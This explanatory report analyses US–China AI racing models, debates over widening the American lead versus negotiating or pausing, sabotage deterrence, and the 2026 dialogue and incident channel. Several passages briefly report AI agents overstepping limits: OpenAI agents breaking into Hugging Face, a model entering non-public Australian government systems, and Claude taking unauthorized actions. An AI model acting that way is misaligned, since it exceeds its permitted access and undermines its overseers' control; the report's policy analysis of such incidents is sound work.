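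The leader may also lose interest in a deal when the gap is large. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. In their model, the AI leader shares some of its discoveries, and the follower stays out of the race for the most dangerous systems. When the rewards for coming first are high, this works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal. Sharing discoveries can work where payments would fail, because the follower keeps up well enough to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing.

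A lead does help each side respond to cheating. In Gan's model, both countries stop capability research but keep accumulating chips. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. After two years, it would need less than six because it would have more chips, even though the visible gap had not changed. The countries need more monitoring as the warning time shrinks, and in Gan's main example the burden outweighs the benefit after about 19 months.

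If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start. The agreement would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that much at the same price. China's chip shortage would therefore make an agreement easier to keep. But the follower has less to gain from cooperating if it expects to lose a renewed race. Raising the leader's expected share of control in such a race from 50 to 55 percent shortens the period in which the agreement is worthwhile from 19 to 11 months.

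Rivals might also slow down without a formal agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that share a risk of disaster, which grows as the most capable system moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate levels, and only restraint is stable at high levels. When the companies show restraint, the leader eventually stops or slows down until the follower catches up, and then they continue together. This suggests that a leader can accept losing its lead if the alternative is dangerous enough.

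Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. But the follower in their model adds no danger of its own, because the risk depends only on the most capable system. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies hide their newest models, as American companies already do, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

### Which assumptions fit the United States and China?

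The assumption that the race ends with the first winner has fit poorly so far. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched American models within months, and nothing the leaders have built has stopped them. The assumption might fit better if one country developed an AI that could prevent others from building their own. A lead would then be extremely valuable, but both governments would also have much more to fear from losing. The variable e measures that fear, and when it is higher, the leader needs a larger lead to be safe.

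It is more reasonable to assume that a disaster would harm both countries, at least for shared catastrophic risks. The models also mostly assume that each country would rather lose the race than share a catastrophe, so they would not apply to a government that preferred catastrophe to defeat.

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader always uses its lead for safety because it can't use it for anything else. Real companies can use a lead to win customers and investors, and the July 2026 incidents showed that they may not take even the precautions available to them.

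The assumption of two united players is the hardest to defend. In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, Δ is the gap between the best and second-best teams, even if both are in the same country. The United States has several companies at or near the frontier. Suppose two of them have capabilities of 1 and 0.95 and the best Chinese company has 0.5. If the two American companies acted as one team, their lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety at an enmity of e = 0.5. If they race each other, Δ is only 0.05, which gives a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 percent chance of disaster. Enmity between American companies may be lower than between the two countries, but even at e = 0.1 the chance of disaster would be 50 percent.

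Gan (2026) models this domestic race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three companies racing each other finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power they devote to capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only partly and much of the benefit is lost. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

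China's lag could therefore give American companies time to slow down together, but it gives each company little reason to slow down alone. In Gan's model of the two countries, American companies could pause together for only 12 months before China caught up. If China paused too, the pause could last longer. A 24-month pause by both countries would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if the race ended when the first country finished, but the chance would still be 79 percent if the other country then completed its own development.

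## Should the leader widen its lead first or negotiate now?

People who agree that the danger is shared can still disagree about when the United States should negotiate over it. Some want Washington to build a larger lead first, while others want it to negotiate now. Still others want it to slow down alone while it is ahead, do without an agreement, or threaten to sabotage any AI project that becomes too dangerous. Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts, because a government has a reason to wait if it expects its lead to grow and a reason to hurry if it expects the lead to shrink.

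### Widen the lead first

*2028*, Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026, makes the fullest case for building a lead. It argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in the chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models. In its favourable scenario, an ability that appears in an American model in 2028 does not reach China until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules.

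Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts in the meantime, but it thinks they will go best when the United States has a large lead. It expects such a lead to ease the pressure to skimp on testing and to give Washington something to bargain with. Anthropic also wants a lead for a reason that no safety agreement would address. It fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best models to automate repression, and it says Beijing could have used Mythos Preview to break into American infrastructure if a Chinese developer had built it first.

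A lead of that size would require a sharp change in the trend. A Chinese lag of seven months in mid-2026 would grow to 12 months by mid-2028 if Chinese developers advanced at about 80 percent of the American pace, and to 24 months if they advanced at about 30 percent. The 12-month lead seems achievable if the chip rule of November 2026 works. The 24-month lead looks much less likely, since the longest lag in Epoch AI's series is 14 months.

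Arbel and Tokson reply that racing ahead often speeds up the follower too, because AI knowledge leaks easily. They concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories, capital and practical know-how that nobody can download. This exception helps Anthropic's case, because its plan relies mainly on chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It also argues that developers need computing power to find better algorithms, so algorithms cannot make up for a lack of chips for long.

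Timing is a bigger problem for the plan. Three weeks after *2028* came out, Anthropic published a warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the warning said this could happen within two years. If so, the most dangerous period could begin while the United States was still building the lead meant to make that period manageable.

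Anthropic's position has moved since May. In the company's June report, *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that it would expect to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, verifiably did the same. After the July incidents, Anthropic called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

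A company can support both chip controls and coordinated pacing without contradiction, but the two statements imply different timetables. If talks go best from a large lead, Washington should build that lead before it asks Beijing for much. A mechanism set up "as soon as possible" would have to start with a lead of a few months. Anthropic has not explained how it would choose between these timetables.

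Chinese readers have another reason to be wary of Anthropic's call for a slowdown. Fudan University notes that the company had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days earlier. The timing does not make Anthropic's argument wrong, but Beijing can see that a slowdown that kept every developer in its current position would benefit the leading company.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would start on both at once. It advises the US government to extend the American lead, to gain time for managing automated AI research, and to create options for international cooperation (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*). However, measures that extend the lead may make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

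### Spend the lead

A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses the time it gains. For example, American developers could slow down together without waiting for China.

Suppose they stop improving their models altogether while Chinese developers continue at the usual pace. With a lead of L months, the two countries are level after L months. If both merely slow down, they are level after

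L / (f − r) months,

where r is the leader's speed and f the follower's, each as a fraction of the leader's normal pace. If f is no greater than r, the follower never catches up.

| What happens | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stops, follower keeps its speed | 3 months | 7 months | 18 months |
| Leader halves its speed, follower keeps its speed | 6 | 14 | 36 |
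| Leader stops, follower falls to half speed | 6 | 14 | 36 |
| Leader falls to half speed, follower to three-quarters | 12 | 28 | 72 |

L is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, including the leader's unreleased models. It averaged about six and a half months in past cases. If US developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would therefore probably catch up in about half a year, or later if they slowed down too.

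MTS Live's *America First* suggests that if Chinese progress depends heavily enough on copying public American models, Washington could slow AI progress worldwide by slowing its own companies, without a treaty. The author calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models, but nobody has yet done this convincingly. Complete dependence is unlikely, because American laboratories have adopted several techniques that Chinese laboratories pioneered.

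MTS Live also points out that American companies could slow their public releases much more than their internal work. That would limit copying and protect the American lead, but the companies would reach each new danger as quickly as before.

Slowing down alone is attractive mainly because it doesn't require Beijing's consent. Its main drawback is that the leader can use up its lead only once. When the pause ends, the two countries are level, in the neck-and-neck race that Anthropic warns about, with models at least as capable as those that prompted the pause. The safety work done during the pause has to justify that outcome. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi doubts that a leader would often be willing to use up its lead completely.

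Ordinary safety rules cost far less than a pause. In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that they would add about 2 percent to the cost of training a large new model. He looked at American bills that required large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Two non-profit groups were doing similar tests on budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do the work itself, or about a thousandth of the training cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity might raise the true cost tenfold, to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for future rules on outside audits and on tracking the location of chips.

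Alexander puts the American advantage in computing power at ten to one and takes it to be worth a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2 percent rise in training costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to one and shorten the lead by only about three to six days. He also cites an estimate that selling China advanced chips could cut the advantage to about two to one, which would shorten the lead by about eight to seventeen months.

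Even if Alexander's estimate were several times too low, the conclusion would still hold for testing and disclosure rules. But if rules doubled the cost of training, they would shorten the lead by roughly four to seven months, which is as long as many estimates of the whole lag. The calculation doesn't cover a pause, and Alexander notes that most people who support a pause want China to join it. He also thinks some safety rules could lengthen the lead, because stronger security keeps out spies as well as containing AI systems, and chip tracking would make smuggling harder.

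It is harder for one company to slow down than for a whole country. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that a pause by a single laboratory would change which laboratory leads without starting the wider deliberation Anthropic wants. A contributor to the online debate *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* disagrees, citing the political effect of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview. Another participant doubts that a pause over vague concerns, followed by a restart without much progress, would send the same signal. Even so, individual companies have begun to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training after the July incidents, and Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

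Pachocki also thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI, though he does not think this excuses recklessness. A leader that stops training them may therefore stop improving the tools that protect it from the follower, at least if those tools require more capable models and not just better use of existing ones.

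### Negotiate now

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to set the pace deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

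That restraint helps explain the letter's support. An early count that thezvi quotes found 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 10 percent of staff), 350 at OpenAI (about 3 percent) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory (about 2 percent). Amodei and Pachocki were among them. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI said that AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI had already called in June for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, usually an advocate of acceleration, said after the intrusion that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*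 (2026)).

The best argument for starting now is that such tools take years to build. Favaro and Clark note that earlier arms control regimes needed decades to develop the machinery and the trust. A government that waits for proof of danger before building them won't be able to slow down when it wants to. Preparing also commits the United States to very little. Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. He thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

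MINT Lab's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes an essay in which Brendan McCord objected to the letter because pacing gives officials nothing stable to regulate, so they would have to rely on discretion and secret evidence. He added that the letter won agreement by being so general that it left out the main dispute. For example, OpenAI argued that a federal evaluator should not be able to block a release, while Anthropic proposed giving the government that power. Brad Carson replied that McCord's standard would also condemn the emergency powers of the Federal Reserve and the Food and Drug Administration. He understood the signatories to want control only over training runs above a compute threshold.

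Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter far too mild. He argued that security measures and oversight would be futile once machines were rapidly improving themselves. McCord's point about generality is more damaging for negotiations with China. The signatories could agree because they left open what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide and how much anyone would give up. Two governments would have to settle all three questions.

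*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes a more ambitious case for cooperation. They wrote it after a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a national programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AI as capable as humans. They argue that the belief used to justify a race also implies that racing is dangerous. A country would race at all costs only if it believed that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would give the winner a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, the rival has every reason to treat the project as a threat to its survival and may go to war to stop it. A system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if its builders lost control of it, and would give whoever controlled it enough power to threaten democracy at home.

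They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer that both hold back, and races only for fear that the other will. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and holding back alone 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 3p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so restraint is the better choice when p is at least one half. If racing alone were worth 4, racing would be better at every value of p. (These payoffs are only illustrative.)

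So a government will see a trust dilemma only if it thinks winning the race is dangerous. Alexander doubts that Beijing does. He describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models that are a year or two behind and winning by putting them into factories, robots and weapons sooner. A government with that view would regard a slowdown as a limit on ordinary economic growth. Xi's warnings about human control and the Chinese reaction to the July incidents suggest official thinking has since changed, but they don't show how far. The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore strongest as a reason for each government to find out what the other believes about superintelligence.

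### No pause and no global rules

On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was due to lead the American side in talks with China that month, ruled out a pause. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, which wants the two governments to discuss pacing, quotes the remark and suggests that if Bessent objects only because he expects China to refuse, a Chinese offer could change his mind, though it admits that the offer might not.

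Chinese behaviour in 2026 gave Bessent some grounds for his forecast. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. Chinese companies were closing the gap, which gave Beijing little reason to stop, and China's leaders were promoting open models and founding their own international AI organisation. This shows that China was not slowing down on its own, but not what it would do if the United States offered to slow down too. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials ask China directly.

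Each country can also use the other as an excuse not to pause. Alexander points out that China has its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America. If officials on both sides reason as Bessent did, neither will pause, and each will take the other's failure to pause as proof that it was right.

At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to prevent security risks. But according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry recorded Trump as also calling for cooperation with China on "super intelligence". His opposition to global regulation therefore counts against an international body like the one OpenAI proposed, but much less against a bilateral agreement.

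Some sceptics think a slowdown would be impractical even if both presidents wanted one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control. Anthropic largely agrees that it would be difficult. Favaro and Clark write that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. This is a strong objection to a pause that relies on promises, but a weak one to an agreement to exchange warnings or testing methods, because a country would gain much less by breaking that kind of agreement.

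### Threaten sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence as a substitute for trust. They think a state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the rival's project. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then openly attack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Because every major power could do this to the others, none could expect to complete a bid for dominance. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

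Sabotage gives a country that is behind a way to restrain the leader. China would not need the best model to damage an American data centre, so its lag would weaken its position in a race but leave it most of its power to disrupt one. The threat of sabotage might also give both governments a reason to negotiate, since a leader that wanted to avoid attack could let its rival confirm that a project was not a bid for dominance.

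Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst, explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) why the nuclear comparison is weak. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual and often hidden, so rivals may not know when to act and may disagree about what would justify an attack. They also could not be sure an attack would do more than delay the project. The July incidents support his point about visibility, because OpenAI itself was slow to notice the Hugging Face intrusion, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company.

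Arbel and Tokson question whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence. Many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might be unable to disable them. If deterrence would survive a rival's superintelligence, a country has less reason to risk war to stop the rival from building it. If deterrence would fail, the threat of sabotage becomes more credible but also more dangerous, because a false alarm could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

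Deterrence of this kind also doesn't address some shared dangers, such as a criminal who downloads an open-weight model or an accident in a project that no rival considered threatening. It fits badly with a policy of widening the lead, because the further ahead the United States gets, the more reason China has to use sabotage.

### What each side would want from a deal

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to gain from any rule that slows everyone down, while Salib expects it to refuse a deal that keeps it in second place. Both can be right, because China's interest depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the best American model is eight points ahead of China's best on Epoch's index, and China needs seven months to gain eight points.

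- If both countries stop where they are, China stays eight points behind for as long as the deal lasts.
- If both halve their speed, the gap is still eight points, but China now needs 14 months to cover it.
- If both accept a ceiling a little above the present American level, China can catch up while the American companies wait.

A freeze therefore favours the leader, while a ceiling lets the follower catch up. This is a problem for the argument from absolute capability, because if models become dangerous at a certain level, the natural rule is a ceiling just below it. American negotiators could accept a ceiling if they cared more about the danger than about staying ahead, or if they could keep an advantage in something the ceiling did not cover, such as the number of chips.

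China has something to offer even while it is behind, because American controls on dangerous models would do little good if criminals could get similar models from China. Geopolitechs points out that reviews of new American models would also slow their release and help Chinese developers catch up. For both reasons, Washington would want China to adopt matching rules. China has this bargaining power as long as its models are capable enough to be dangerous, because it can then undermine American controls.

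People disagree about how large a US lead would bring the two sides to negotiate. McGuire, the former White House official, expects Beijing to negotiate seriously only when it is 18 to 24 months behind. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. If both views are right, a 24-month lead would make China readier to talk and the United States less interested.

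Events in 2026 fit the Chinese account fairly well. Washington showed little interest in official AI talks for most of Trump's first year back in office, then put AI on the summit agenda in April, as estimates of the gap fell to six to twelve months. But Mythos Preview appeared in the same month and gave Washington a separate reason to worry, so the timing does not prove that the smaller gap caused the change.

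In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it offered to give them up once an international authority controlled atomic energy. The leader made this offer at the height of its advantage, which counts against the Chinese observation. But the Soviet Union, despite being far behind, demanded that Washington destroy its bombs first, and it tested a bomb of its own in 1949, which counts against McGuire. The first treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear missiles came in 1972, when they were roughly level. One plausible reason for the Soviet refusal is that the Americans would have kept their knowledge of how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop before acquiring it. China could object to a freeze in AI on the same grounds.

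### Why deals fail when power is shifting

A leader whose advantage is growing seems to have a good reason to wait, because it can expect better terms later. The follower can see this too, which makes a deal harder to reach today, because the leader cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength to demand more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses it to explain why states sometimes fight even though both would prefer a settlement.

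Suppose two countries divide benefits worth 100 each year for two years. This year the follower is strong enough to insist on 40. Next year the leader will be further ahead, and the follower will be able to insist on only 20. The follower could also take drastic action now, such as sabotage, which would stop the leader from pulling further ahead but destroy some of the benefits. That would leave the follower with 35 a year and the leader with 50.

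Over two years, a lasting 60–40 split would give the leader 120 and the follower 80. Both countries would do worse if the follower took drastic action, which would leave them with 100 and 70. But the follower knows that the leader will reopen the deal next year, so it expects 40 the first year and 20 the second, a total of 60. It therefore chooses drastic action, which gives it 70.

The leader can sometimes solve this by making concessions in advance. If it gave the follower 55 this year, the follower would expect 75 in total and would have no reason to act. In AI, the leader might offer trade concessions or access to technology. Advanced chips would be the most attractive offer to Beijing and the riskiest for Washington, because they would speed up Chinese development. Advance concessions fail if the expected shift is too large for one year's benefits to offset.

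If China is catching up, the problem is reversed, and Washington has to fear that Beijing will sign an agreement while it is weak and abandon it once it is strong. Optimism on both sides is even worse for a deal. If American officials expect chip controls to widen the gap, and Chinese officials expect their developers to close it, each side thinks it will get better terms by waiting. One of them must be wrong, but they may not find out which for years.

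Geopolitechs also reports that many Chinese observers don't trust American commitments to last, since Congress or a later president could undo them. Some fear that China could make real concessions, only for American politicians to later cite the same arrangements as evidence that it was not complying. A larger American lead would worsen these fears, because China would be less able to respond if the United States walked away.

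Waiting is also risky for the leader, because a serious accident could happen during the delay. If the chance of one were 1 percent a month, the chance of at least one over two years would be about 21 percent. The real figure is unknown, but the leader has to weigh some such risk against better terms that it hopes for and may not get. Work on the tools for a slowdown is the easiest part to begin early, because both countries can decide later whether to use them.

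An agreement can survive a shift in power if neither side would want to break it afterwards. A promise to warn the other government about an AI system that has escaped control probably meets this condition, because the country giving the warning wants help containing the system, or at least wants the other country not to mistake the system's actions for an attack. A promise not to build the most powerful systems is much more fragile, because a country that was pulling ahead would have more to gain by leaving.

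## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These agreements are not treaties and do not limit how capable a model either country may build. Trump and Bessent have described two further understandings from November 2026, which do not appear in China's official account.

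| Understanding | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (November 2024) | White House summary | Official summary, with similar wording |
| Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI (May and September 2026) | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry statement, May; list of summit outcomes, September |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | White House fact sheet | List of summit outcomes |
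| Humans involved in major military decisions (November 2026) | Television interview with Bessent | No public confirmation |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November 2026) | Television interview with Trump | Not in the official account |

### Talks under Biden

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Both governments called the talks constructive, but neither made any commitments, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

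The two presidents made a more definite commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. It covers only that decision, so software may still analyse warning signals or recommend a strike, as long as a person decides. The presidents did not define human control or agree on a way to verify it. They also called for care in developing military AI generally, but did not name any system or practice to avoid.

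In October 2025, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, for the first time since Trump's return to office. The main result was a trade truce. China's account of the meeting mentioned AI only in a list of areas where the two countries could cooperate.

### Beijing and Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said the leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI, but he gave no date, agenda or lead official for the dialogue. Some news outlets reported that the two leaders had signed an AI safety pact, which is a much stronger claim than the official Chinese wording supports. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they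 left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described a safety "protocol" as still under discussion, and her colleague Paul Triolo said the summit had shown the need for a real dialogue.

Lee also explained why being behind might make Beijing want one. In Lee's account, Chinese officials first treated Mythos Preview as American hype or a pretext for restricting China's access, then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed.

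The governments held their first talks under the new plan on 20 September in New York. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads China's trade negotiations, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the trade-consultation mechanism and said follow-up work would continue within that mechanism (Wallstreetcn, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Bessent told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to agree on what the main risks were, and named runaway agents and non-state actors.

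Trump played down expectations before he met Xi in Washington on 24 September. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House, however, Xi publicly urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026).

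The two governments' written accounts of the summit nevertheless match closely. The American one is a fact sheet, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes. The Chinese one is a list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both contain a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. They differ in two details:

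- The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list has "AI" throughout and no agreement about the name.
- In the American version the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and in the Chinese version "in November 2026".

The first difference is mostly cosmetic, though it could cause trouble if the governments ever need a legal definition of what the dialogue covers. The second became important in November, when it was unclear whether the promised exchange had happened.

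In both versions, the dialogue obliges the governments only to talk. They did not promise to share test results, adopt a common standard or restrain any developer. The Chinese list also includes a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two militaries will conclude "as soon as possible". The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it could reduce the risk of mistaking a malfunction for an attack. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that such working-level arrangements could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy alone (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

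### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted next. He expected the two sides to compare best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue listed neither topic, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

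Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour and discussed trade, Taiwan and Iran as well as AI. The Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), contains one sentence from Xi on AI, in which he said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The readout uses Trump's term, "super intelligence", when reporting his call for cooperation, but uses "AI" when reporting Xi's remarks.

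The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC that day. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes it as an agreement to establish safety measures, but in the quoted remarks Trump said only that he and Xi thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails, and that they "didn't get into the definition". The Chinese readout doesn't mention guardrails. At most, the two leaders shared an opinion, and neither government can be held to an undefined minimum.

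Bessent described the military understanding the next day, also on television. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

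These versions would have very different effects. Suppose an officer approves an attack by a swarm of drones, and software then chooses each target. The attack satisfies the last version because a human was involved in launching it, but it may violate the first because the software chose the targets alone. Bessent did not say which version the leaders had discussed, or what makes a military action "major".

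China has not publicly confirmed any of the three. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with all of them, but he applied it to AI in general and did not mention weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted nine days after the summit that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Beijing's silence makes this understanding weaker than the narrower one from Lima, which both governments put in writing. Bessent may still be right, since leaders often agree on things that their governments leave out of a readout.

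It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson would not say when the dialogue would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred reporters to the responsible Chinese authorities (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date. A week later, after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as planned for that month. There was no public sign of a separate session by early December.

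The two presidents' hour-long meeting in Shenzhen could not have covered the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had promised. The governments could still argue that the summit was the promised exchange. The Korea Times had interpreted the American wording that way in September, and Bessent said before the summit that it would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, during the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Reuters expects that meeting to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The plan could include AI, since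 Guo described the AI dialogue in September as part of building that relationship.

### How the incident channel would work

In the September texts, the two governments promise only that the channel will exist. Bessent has since described it as a direct way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compare the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it is not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

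*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats before the September summit. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, proposes that the two sides first decide what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.

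The two approaches could produce different alerts about the same events. OpenAI's agents were out of control when they broke into Hugging Face, but the victim was a private company and the damage was small, so Washington might not have considered it a national security threat. If a criminal used a downloaded copy of Kimi to shut down American hospitals, the threat to national security would be obvious, but the model would be doing what its user asked. It is also unclear whether Beijing would have to report such an attack. The model would be Chinese, but neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government would be running it, and they might not know about the attack.

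It is similarly unclear from the public texts whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about incidents in other countries. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. China was not the victim, but it might want to know that an American model had entered a foreign government's system.

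Neither government has named an agency to staff the line. Bessent and He have led the talks so far, but a finance ministry or a trade office would need outside help to work out why an AI agent was attacking a power company. The staff would also depend on AI companies to notice and report problems promptly, which OpenAI failed to do in July. If the victim had been Chinese, though, Beijing could have used the line to ask about the attack.

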